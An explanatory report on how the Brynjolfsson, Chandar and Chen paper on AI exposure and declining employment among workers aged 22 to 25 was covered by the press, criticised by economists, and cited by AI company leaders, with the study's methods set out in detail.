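# How Bharat Chandar's "Canaries in the Coal Mine" paper was received in the media and in policy debate

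## What the paper found and the debate it entered

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is an economics paper on how employment in the United States changed after generative AI tools such as ChatGPT came into wide use. All three worked at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and they released the paper on August 26, 2025. Using the payroll records of millions of workers, they found a "13 percent relative decline in employment" among early-career workers (ages 22 to 25) in the occupations with the most AI exposure. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or speed up. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The title compares these young workers to the canaries that miners once used to detect gas, which affected the birds first.

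The paper drew attention largely because of its data. People had argued for months about whether AI was taking graduates' first jobs, but most of their evidence came from interviews, job advertisements and surveys too small to settle the matter. Derek Thompson, a journalist who had helped start the argument and had since come to agree with the skeptics, wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger* that the new results were making him reconsider. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replaced the paper's headline number with 19 percent, which is based on a different measure.

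### The argument of spring and summer 2025

In *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*, published in The Atlantic in April 2025, Thompson raised the possibility that companies were giving ChatGPT the work they used to give to new graduates. This was one of several explanations he offered for the unusually high unemployment rate among recent college graduates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had just reported as 5.8 percent. In May, Semafor's *Tech companies are hiring fewer early career workers, report says* (2025) described an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that the early-career share of new hires at technology companies had roughly halved since just before the pandemic.

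The most widely repeated claim that spring was a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late May he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. As evidence, the article cited layoff announcements, executives' private remarks and the speed of AI development, but no employment statistics. It also noted that, according to Anthropic's research, people were still using AI mainly to help them with their work. Amodei expected use to shift toward having AI do the work itself, possibly within a couple of years.

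Amodei's forecast came three months before the Stanford paper, so it could not have been based on it. Instead, the forecast influenced the paper. The August version cites the Axios interview among technology executives' warnings about job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly name the forecast in the introduction to the November 2025 version as an example of the concern that motivated the study, citing Morris's (2025) report, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*.

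Skeptics had responded with a strong case by July and August. In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force in greater numbers or moving to less exposed occupations. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment had crept up for both the exposed and the less exposed.

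Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analyses with five different measures of exposure. With two of them, unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag judged these differences "really quite small." Brynjolfsson's team later used one of those two measures, so the choice of measure may explain a small part of the disagreement between the two studies.

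Slashdot's *Graduate Job Postings Plummet, But AI May Not Be the Primary Culprit* (2025) summarized an analysis of job advertisements by John Burn-Murdoch and colleagues at the Financial Times. Graduate postings had dropped 43 percent in the United States since the launch of ChatGPT and by nearly two-thirds in Britain. But the drop did not closely follow AI exposure. British graduate openings fell 65 percent in software development and 55 percent in civil engineering. US government data likewise showed no clear link between an occupation's exposure and its loss of young workers between 2022 and 2024. Economists pointed instead to economic uncertainty, offshoring, scarcer venture capital and the correction after pandemic-era hiring.

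The economics blogger Noah Smith drew the skeptical findings together in *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (2025), arguing that every alarm about AI and jobs so far had turned out to be false. One of his main reasons, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025), came from Martha Gimbel of The Budget Lab: most of the unemployment gap between new graduates and other workers had opened before generative AI existed, and since 2022 the gap had stayed below its 2021 peak.

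In early August, Fortune (2025) reported that the economist Brad DeLong thought graduates were struggling more than ever relative to other workers, but that he blamed the economy. A few days later, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs said that unemployment among technology workers in their twenties had risen by roughly 3 percent since January, far more than among other young people (Fortune, 2025).

### Why surveys could not settle it

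Chandar had written one of the skeptical studies himself. Earlier in 2025, he used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment rate, to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. He found little difference in the overall trend. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) recalls that he began the payroll project inclined to think that AI was having "at most a minimal impact" on the labor market, though he was very unsure about young workers.

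He was unsure because the survey reaches so few of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that in a given month it includes 26 to 53 software developers aged 22 to 25, and 2 to 14 home health aides of that age. As a rule of thumb, a random count of 40 people will be off by about six (the square root of 40), or 16 percent, through chance alone. Estimates for these groups often swing by 20 percent or more from one month to the next, so a real fall of 20 percent over almost three years would be hard to detect.

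The same problem undermined some of the alarming coverage. Many articles cited a New York Fed chart that put unemployment among recent computer engineering graduates at 7.5 percent. That figure came from the American Community Survey, which is much larger, but the 95 percent confidence interval still ran from 4 to 11 percent, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. Household surveys can detect more in bigger groups. In a Federal Reserve paper, *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) later used the Current Population Survey to show that employment growth among coders of all ages slowed sharply after the release of ChatGPT, though their number kept rising. The open question in August 2025 was about the youngest workers in particular occupations, and economists needed a different kind of data to answer it.

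### How the study works

ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, handles pay for firms with more than 25 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only full-time employees with a recorded job title, at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 (through July 2025 in the August version). The resulting ADP analysis sample had between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. It does not perfectly represent the economy, because firms that use ADP tend to grow faster than average and the Northeast is somewhat overrepresented.

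Brynjolfsson's team then sorted occupations into quintiles by AI exposure. Their main measure comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who took each occupation's tasks from a US government database and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to estimate whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the language model alone would be enough, and counts half if it would also need additional software. An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 of the first kind and 6 of the second, therefore scores (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55. Health aides are in the lowest quintile and marketing managers in the fourth, while software developers and customer service agents are among the most exposed.

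The authors then counted the workers in six age bands within each quintile and scaled each count to equal 1 in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI exposure made no difference, the lines for the five quintiles would stay close together. They largely did for older workers but spread apart for workers aged 22 to 25.

That pattern might have had nothing to do with AI. If young people in exposed occupations happened to work at firms that suffered most from higher interest rates, for example, their numbers would have fallen anyway. To deal with this the authors produced a within-firm estimate, which compares more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. For each age group they fitted the equation

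log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

where y is the number of workers that firm f employs in exposure quintile q in month t. The α term captures how many people the firm normally employs in that quintile. The β term absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in that month. What remains, γ, is the change in a quintile relative to the least exposed quintile.

Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in its most exposed jobs and 100 in its least exposed. If a bad year cuts both groups to 90, γ is zero. If the exposed group falls to 80 while the other falls to 90, γ is the logarithm of 80/90, about −0.12, or a relative fall of 12 log points (a log point is 0.01 on this scale). The paper reports a fall of that size for early-career workers. The estimate uses only firms with at least ten workers in the age group in every month, which excludes the smallest employers.

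Finally, "Canaries in the Coal Mine" distinguishes automation, where AI takes over a task, from augmentation, where it helps a person do the task. Exposure scores can't separate the two, so the paper uses the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Anthropic matched several million conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and had Claude classify each one by type. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or repeatedly feeds back error messages until the result works, and as augmentation if the user refines a draft with Claude, learns about a subject or has their own work checked. The index covers only users of Anthropic's product, and Amodei co-wrote the paper that introduced it, but the employment counts come entirely from ADP.

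### The six facts

The August 2025 version of the paper organizes its results as follows:

1. Employment of early-career workers fell in the most exposed occupations. By July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while older developers had become more numerous. Among health aides the youngest group grew fastest.
2. Employment as a whole kept growing, but for young workers it stagnated. In the two most exposed quintiles, early-career employment fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of workers aged 35 to 49 rose by more than 9 percent. In the other three quintiles, every age group grew by between 6 and 13 percent.
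3. The declines appeared where people mostly use AI for automation. Occupations with the highest share of augmentation had some of the fastest growth in young employment.
4. The gap persisted inside firms. The within-firm estimate for early-career workers was the 12 log points described above, which the abstract gives as 13 percent. Estimates for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.
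5. Pay hardly moved. Trends in annual salary differed little by age or exposure.
6. The results survived most changes to the sample. They were similar without computer occupations, without firms in the information sector, and for men and women separately. They also held in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, which counts against remote work and offshoring as the whole explanation.

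The third fact is the most suggestive of these, since there is no obvious reason why a general slump in white-collar hiring would spare occupations where people use AI as an assistant. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the occupations with the lowest augmentation shares hardly appear in Claude conversations. The comparison is therefore partly between occupations where people use Claude and occupations where they rarely do.

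### What "13 percent" refers to

A relative decline is a fall measured against a comparison group, and it can be much larger than the fall in a group's own numbers. The raw counts from the second fact show how. Here each group's employment in late 2022 is set to 100:

| Group | Late 2022 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | 100 | 94 |
| Aged 22–25, three less exposed quintiles | 100 | between 106 and 113 |
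| Aged 35–49, two most exposed quintiles | 100 | more than 109 |

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell by only 6 percent, but it fell by between 11 and 17 percent relative to that of young people in less exposed occupations (94/106 and 94/113). At least half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The 13 percent is also a relative decline, calculated more carefully within firms. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, led its own summary of the paper with the 6 percent.

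The 6 percent decline compares headcounts at two dates, so it doesn't mean that 6 in every 100 young workers lost their jobs. People move through the age band as they get older. A developer who was 24 in October 2022 had aged out of it by July 2025. If firms hire fewer 22-year-olds, the number of workers in the band falls even when nobody is dismissed. Chandar describes the finding as a slowdown in entry-level hiring.

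The headline figure of 13 percent slightly overstates the decline implied by the regression. A fall of 12 log points is about 11 percent, and 13 percent is roughly the rise needed to undo it. For example, a fall from 90 to 80 is about 11 percent, while a rise from 80 back to 90 is 12.5 percent. The November version pairs 15 log points with 16 percent in the same way. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

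### What the authors disclaimed

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" offers descriptive evidence of what happened. Showing that AI caused it would require something closer to an experiment. "This is not a causal test, to be clear," Brynjolfsson told Thompson, since nobody had assigned the technology to some firms and withheld it from others. He also declined to tell TIME that AI was definitely causing unemployment. The paper calls its findings only "consistent with the hypothesis" of an early AI effect on entry-level jobs, and it cautions that other factors may have played a part.

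"Canaries in the Coal Mine" suggests a reason AI might affect young workers first. Language models learn from what people have written down, which overlaps with what students learn in classrooms, while experienced workers also rely on knowledge that nobody has recorded. Brynjolfsson called this explanation "a little speculative," and the payroll data do not test it.

Two further limits matter for the later dispute. The within-firm estimate removes shocks that hit a whole firm, but not shocks that hit only its exposed jobs. If firms hired too many young developers during the pandemic and then cut back, the decline would look like an effect of AI, so the authors also ran the checks listed under the sixth fact. They also had no data on which firms had adopted AI.

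The other limit is that when the authors extended their data back to 2018, the most exposed quintile on the main exposure measure had grown more slowly since around 2020, well before ChatGPT. Economists call this a pre-trend, and it weakens the case that a later event caused the divergence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged the concern and answered that the measures built from Claude usage showed no such early gap.

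## Press coverage and the first objections, August 2025 to February 2026

### The first week of coverage

Most reporters who covered the paper in its first week described its findings accurately. The longer articles mentioned that the number of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown, and that young workers fared better where AI helps with their work than where it does the work for them. The coverage was less faithful to the paper's caution about causation, especially in headlines.

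On the day the paper was released, the Wall Street Journal ran Justin Lahart's *There Is Now Clearer Evidence AI Is Wrecking Young Americans’ Job Prospects* (2025), which opened by stating that AI was "profoundly limiting" some young people's employment prospects. Lahart was more careful in the rest of the article, describing the weakness as relative to other occupations and noting that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. He also noted that ChatGPT had arrived while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and the pandemic hiring surge was fading. He thought the new research helped separate the effect of AI from those factors, a claim economists later disputed.

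Lichtenberg's (2025) Fortune story, *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, also kept the word "relative." Its headline presented a "significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers as the study's finding. Those words come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' abstract, where they follow "consistent with the hypothesis," a phrase the headline left out. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds*, left out the same qualification. Lichtenberg also wrote that the analysis "rules out" interest-rate shocks, although the within-firm estimate removes only shocks that hit a whole firm. He gave "the AI revolution" as the cause of the stagnation in young employment, whereas the paper traced it to falling numbers in AI-exposed jobs, which describes which jobs shrank but not why.

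CNBC's coverage, by contrast, was more careful about causation than about the size of the decline. Newsio's *AI adoption linked to 13% decline in jobs for young U.S. workers* (2025), which carried CNBC's text, claimed only a link in its headline. But the article, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Generative AI adoption linked to 13% decline in U.S. jobs*, reported "a 13% decline in employment since 2022" without the word "relative." Readers would naturally take this to mean that 13 in every 100 of these jobs had gone, about twice the actual fall in headcount. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also dropped the word in *Young workers face AI replacement in U.S. workplaces, study finds* (2025), and wrote that AI was beginning to "displace" entry-level employees.

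CBS News' *New study sheds light on what kinds of workers are losing jobs* began by stating flatly that AI "is replacing entry-level workers." It explained that the 13 percent figure was a comparison, but wrongly said the comparison was with older workers in the same fields. The figure compares young people in jobs exposed to AI with young people in the least exposed jobs.

CBS and Gizmodo also wrongly described the contrast between automation and augmentation as a matter of what employers intended to do with AI. "Canaries in the Coal Mine" sorted occupations by how people used Claude for the tasks involved, and its authors had no information about employers' intentions.

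Elsewhere the same mismatch between headline and text recurred:

- The Star's *AI is already cutting jobs* (2025), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, correctly gave the decline as relative to less exposed roles.
- The Decoder's *AI tools like ChatGPT sharply reduce jobs for young workers* likewise gave "a relative 13 percent."
- Neowin's *Study: AI wiping out entry-level jobs for young workers* quoted the "consistent with the hypothesis" wording in its first paragraph.
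- HCAMag's *AI-exposed industries hiring fewer young workers, study finds* managed a headline that claimed no cause at all.

The authors are partly responsible for the causal reading. Their subtitle presents the findings as facts about the "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence," and Brynjolfsson told CBS that this was the first clear evidence of "these kinds of employment effects." Chandar was more guarded. He wrote in a social media post, quoted by the Star, that the authors did not want to claim that AI explained all the patterns in their data.

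### Thompson, the American Enterprise Institute and Chandar's own assessment

Derek Thompson had considered the argument over whether AI was already affecting young workers "well and truly settled" in the skeptics' favor. The Stanford paper moved him to "plausibly yes," which he counted as the fourth answer to that question in five months. He ended his article by calling the paper the most compelling evidence yet of an effect.

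Thompson's interview with Brynjolfsson and Chandar gave readers a better account of the evidence than most news stories did. Brynjolfsson explained that what companies had been telling him conflicted with the findings of studies, and that the team had listed every rival explanation they could think of, including remote work, overhiring at technology firms and interest rates. He said the results "still showed through clearly," but added that they were a correlation and not a causal test.

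Chandar claimed slightly more than the data supported on one point. Thompson asked whether AI might cut young jobs in one department of a company while adding them in another, where people use it as an aid. "Exactly," Chandar replied, citing the within-firm estimate. That estimate shows exposed jobs shrinking relative to less exposed jobs at the same firm. But it is based only on jobs' exposure to AI, so it can't show that departments using AI as an aid grew.

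Three days after the paper came out, *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025), a blog post from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), called AI "a likely driver" of graduates' difficulties. It also relayed criticisms from Reason magazine that starting the comparison in 2022 might capture the tech sector's post-pandemic correction, that ADP's clients are not typical firms, and that the study left out the nearly 30 percent of workers with no recorded job title. AEI still concluded that AI was "probably disrupting the labor market."

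AEI, like much of the coverage, treated the finding as being about people with four-year degrees. The paper covers everyone aged 22 to 25, including customer service agents, most of whom don't need a degree. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the split between more and less AI-exposed occupations is clearer among occupations with few college graduates than among those with many.

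In an October essay listing 14 things that economists did or did not know about AI and work, Chandar wrote that he still thought the effect on total employment was probably small. But he had changed his mind about young workers, and now believed AI "may have contributed a meaningful amount" to the slowdown in entry-level hiring. The contrast between the results for automation and augmentation struck him most. He said readers who wanted stronger proof of causation should change their beliefs less than he had.

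He questioned whether the studies had measured an effect of AI at all and whether their data represented the wider economy. The first question worried him more. His ideal remedy was an experiment in which an AI company offered discounts to randomly chosen firms, so that economists could compare hiring at firms that did and did not receive them. Preferably, the experiment would have started in the early days of the technology and run for months or years.

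### The objection from Google's economists

The most detailed challenge came in January 2026 from Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, and his colleague Zanna Iscenko. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a guest essay published by the Economic Innovation Group, they argued that the fall in employment among young workers resulted mainly from the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades.

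Critics first questioned the timing. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. For AI to be the cause, firms across the country would have had to decide that it could replace junior staff, rebuild their systems around it and change their hiring in that time. The version of ChatGPT designed for large companies did not launch until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

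Chandar had criticized that survey's adoption estimates in October because only 16 percent of firms responded and the question might exclude office work. Ramp, which tracks business spending, put adoption at 44 percent in its own data. But that figure describes 2025, so it is weak evidence for mass replacement in early 2023.

Iscenko and Curto Millet then looked at hiring directly, using more than 238 million US job postings from the data company Lightcast. They grouped occupations using the same AI exposure measure as the Stanford paper. Postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, so the slump began more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They argued that employment fell later because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

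They use arithmetic to explain why a general hiring slump would show up only among the youngest workers. In their example, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest band, ages 22 to 25, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the band shrinks by a quarter. Each older band loses its oldest members but gains the same number from the band below, so its size doesn't change. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look as if it targets the young.

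This explains the age pattern well, but not why young people in exposed occupations did worse than young people elsewhere. That would require hiring to have fallen most in exposed occupations, and Iscenko and Curto Millet did find that job postings fell most there. They also found that postings for junior and senior jobs in those occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing juniors in particular. However, postings are an imperfect guide. In August 2025, "Canaries in the Coal Mine" had already cited Chandar's finding that postings had tracked employment only weakly in recent years.

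The evidence that interest rates caused the decline is thinner. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, just as the postings began to fall. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and professional services, against less than 2 percent in the least exposed, and Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these sectors as the most sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for exposed occupations had also fallen further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. These facts make a link to the wider economy plausible, but they do not measure how much any occupation suffers when rates rise. The essay also does not discuss the within-firm estimate, which already accounts for some firms suffering more than others.

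### The authors' reply

The two sides had been in contact before the essay appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet added a note saying that they had written about the August version and that Brynjolfsson's team was revising the paper in response to feedback, including theirs. At their suggestion, the team had tested interest-rate exposure in the November version. It discussed the results more fully in a note on February 9, 2026.

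In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that young workers in exposed jobs begin to fall behind in late 2022 or 2023 in the raw counts, but that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 in the within-firm estimate. They conceded that the earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other causes, and singled out young software developers, whose numbers had dropped because of "various factors."

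In August, Brynjolfsson told the Wall Street Journal that young workers' employment went "in a different direction" after late 2022 and early 2023, and both Fortune and The Star treated the coincidence in timing with ChatGPT's release as evidence that AI was responsible. The February note largely gives up that argument. A decline starting in 2024 fits better with the time firms need to adopt a new technology, but other changes in 2024 could also explain it.

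The authors did not concede the objection about interest rates. Using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both.

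Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research, published by Zens and colleagues in 2020, to support the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes hit workers in easily automated jobs hardest. The two readings may be compatible, since the work that machines could easily automate in 2020 was not necessarily the work that language models can do.

A more formal test came with the August 2026 revision. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the percentage change in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026. They then compared the most and least exposed quintiles, first directly and then after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates:

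| Firms included | No controls | Controlling for interest-rate exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the data since 2018 (main sample) | −0.179 | −0.178 |
| Present in the data since 2021 | −0.193 | −0.174 |

In the main sample, employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed, and the adjustment made almost no difference to this gap. In the other sample, the adjustment reduced the gap by about a tenth.

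The authors caution in a footnote that the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. If so, controlling for these estimates would leave the result unchanged even if interest rates were to blame. The later data are more persuasive evidence against high rates as the main cause, because the gap kept widening until June 2026 even as rates stabilized and then fell.

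Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore have the stronger case about 2022 and early 2023, because hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before AI could have had much effect, and the Stanford authors now largely agree. They have not shown that interest rates caused the fall, or explained why the gap inside firms opened in 2024. The Stanford authors have weakened one rival explanation, but that does not establish that AI is the right one.

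### Other studies from 2025

Iscenko and Curto Millet cited two studies to support their view. In the first, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at The Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey and found no visible break in overall employment trends since ChatGPT's release. This conflicts with the Stanford paper less than it seems to, because the Stanford paper's main finding concerns a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7 percent of the ADP analysis sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed quintiles. If employment among those exposed young workers fell by 13 percent and nothing else changed, total employment would fall by about half a percent.

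The Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is a more serious challenge because it includes what the Stanford team lacked, information on whether workplaces had adopted AI. They asked workers whether their employers encouraged the use of AI, matched the answers to government records, and compared changes at adopting workplaces with changes at others. The effects on earnings and hours were, in Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary, "precise zeros." Early-career employment had fallen in Denmark too, but a September 2025 version of the study found no difference in entry-level hiring between adopters and other firms, so AI adoption did not account for the decline. However, the data run only through 2024, so they would miss most of an effect that began that year.

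Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached the opposite result for the United States. They used online résumés and job postings from the data company Revelio Labs, and counted a firm as an adopter if its postings showed it was bringing in AI. After adoption, employment of young workers fell at these firms relative to others. But some differences between the two groups of firms had appeared before adoption, raising the same concern about pre-trends as in the Stanford data. Chandar suggested that the U.S. and Danish results might differ because of the countries' labor markets, the ways of measuring adoption or the statistical methods, but he did not claim to know which.

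### Commercial interests and ADP's role

The sociologist Antonio Casilli questioned the authors' independence in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*. He pointed out that Brynjolfsson, the paper's first author, runs a side business, Workhelix, which helps companies measure the impact of AI by breaking jobs into tasks. The paper relies on the same approach, and Casilli argued that it risked giving academic credibility to a product Brynjolfsson sells. He also objected to the use of data from Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting AI and whose chief executive had predicted large job losses. Casilli conceded that there was "no formal link" between Brynjolfsson and Anthropic, but he was suspicious because Brynjolfsson had publicly praised the company and helped review an essay by its chief executive.

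Readers should know about the Workhelix interest, but it is a weak reason to doubt the main result. The employment counts come from ADP, and the main exposure measure does not use Anthropic's data. A second measure does, and it gives similar results. The authors rely more heavily on Anthropic to distinguish automation from augmentation and to answer the concern about pre-trends. The paper's most prominent critics also had a commercial interest, since Google sells AI models.

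Casilli's rival explanation was that companies had turned young employees into freelancers. Payroll data could miss such a shift, since freelancers disappear from payroll records even if they keep their work. But he offered no figures for it, and to explain the paper's findings, it would have to have happened mainly to young people in AI-exposed jobs while their older colleagues stayed on the payroll.

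The two 2025 versions thank ADP for access to its data. The August 2026 revision adds that ADP supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab through its corporate affiliate program and sponsors a separate research project there. ADP also has the right to review the paper before publication to prevent the release of confidential information, but the statement gives it no right to change the findings. Other researchers cannot obtain the payroll records to check those findings, but the lab publishes occupation-level results each month, and the authors provide their code on request.

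## How AI company leaders and officials have used the findings

### Amodei's statements after the paper

Within weeks of its release, the press was using the paper to support Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In a September Fortune article, *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z's worst fears about AI*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that 77 percent of businesses using Claude did so for automation, such as handing over whole tasks, and 12 percent for collaborative purposes such as learning. The article then cited the paper's finding of a 13 percent relative decline, followed by Amodei's forecast. Amodei had not made this connection himself. His forecast came from a May interview with Axios, before the paper's release. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Fortune that the usage data was not intended for drawing conclusions about the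 future of the labor market.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...*, reports that Amodei discussed entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts on the CBS program 60 Minutes in November 2025. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs, Push Unemployment to 10–20%* quotes an interview in which he said that AI models were "already quite good at" much of what such people do. He worried that AI would affect jobs more broadly and quickly than earlier technologies had. He based this argument on what AI models can do and used no employment data.

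Amodei reworded the forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios quoted him as writing that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years." This is a weaker claim than the one he made in May 2025, because a job can be disrupted without anyone losing it, but Fortune (2026) described it as a prediction that half of these jobs would be eliminated. Because he kept the range of one to five years, the latest date moved from May 2030 to January 2031. He also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in the essay, warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people, and proposed a progressive tax, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits.

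Amodei sounded more hopeful on May 5, 2026, when he shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people used more power when it became cheaper. Cheaper work can raise demand in the same way. If AI does 90 percent of a lawyer's job, one lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. Law firms then need more lawyers only if lower prices increase the number of cases more than tenfold. If the number only triples, they need 70 percent fewer.

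Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than previous technologies, which could cause a "big disruption" before demand caught up. Lichtenberg also noted that the paradox concerns totals. A law firm's partners could prosper while its first-year associates lose their document review work. The Stanford results are compatible with this, since total employment grew while employment of young people in exposed jobs fell.

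In June, Amodei returned to his more pessimistic view. According to Lichtenberg, he said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He does not cite the Stanford paper in any of these quoted remarks.

### The forecast and the finding in numbers

The table below compares Amodei's original forecast with what had happened by June 2026. The employment figure comes from the August 2026 revision of the paper.

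| | Amodei's forecast, May 2025 | Observed by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Entry-level white-collar workers | Workers aged 22–25 in the more exposed occupations |
| Change in employment | Half of jobs eliminated | About 11 percent fewer workers |
| Period | One to five years | 43 months |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 10–20 percent | 4.2 percent |

The two groups only partly overlap. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, and some exposed young workers, such as customer service agents, may not count as white-collar.

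A fall of 11 percent over 43 months is about 3 percent a year. At that pace, half the jobs would be gone in around 21 years. Even the slow end of Amodei's range, half in five years, would require losses of about 13 percent a year. The difference doesn't refute his forecast, because he expects AI to improve very quickly. According to Axios, he wrote in the January essay that AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential progress continued. But his forecast depends on job losses accelerating sharply, and payroll records from before that acceleration can't show that it will happen.

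The finding offers even less support for the unemployment forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed quintiles make up only about 4 percent of the ADP analysis sample. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by about two percentage points. Reaching 10 percent would require heavy losses among older workers too, and "Canaries in the Coal Mine" found no comparable decline among them. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated that overall unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job.

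New graduates have done worse than workers in general, but their unemployment rate is also far from Amodei's range. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put the rate for new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026.

The paper offers the forecast some support. If AI is going to replace office workers on a large scale, it could plausibly start with young people in exposed jobs, and their employment has fallen. The decline also seems to have come mainly from reduced hiring, so low unemployment doesn't rule out an early effect. But the paper does not establish that AI caused all of the decline, and even if AI did, we could infer little from that about how many jobs it will replace by 2030.

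### What Anthropic's economists found

Massenkoff and McCrory work at Anthropic, which published their study in March 2026. They started from the same exposure scores as the Stanford paper, but counted a task only if people used Claude for it enough at work. They gave automation full weight and augmentation half weight. On this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75 percent of their tasks covered, while about 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no exposure.

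Anthropic's study used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The study could detect an increase of roughly one percentage point relative to unexposed workers, so a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers, from 3 to 6 percent, should have been visible.

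Unemployment was also flat among exposed workers aged 22 to 25. But this test can miss many of the people the Stanford paper is about. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, and someone looking for a first job has no previous job. Others may give up looking for work, and then they no longer count as unemployed.

Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how often young people started new jobs. The share starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2 percent a month. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, with the two shares diverging in 2024. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. This difference was "just barely statistically significant," and there was no such fall among workers over 25.

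This modestly supports the Stanford finding because it comes from different data and the timing matches the within-firm estimate, which also became significant only in 2024. However, the survey includes few young workers, the same weakness that had made Chandar unsure of his own earlier results. Anthropic's economists also mention other explanations: the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. The chart of these results first appeared with the two groups' labels reversed, and TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected it three days later.

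Massenkoff and McCrory describe the Stanford result as a "6–16% fall in employment" among young workers in exposed occupations. That range combines two different measures, the fall in headcount (6%) and the larger relative decline (16%).

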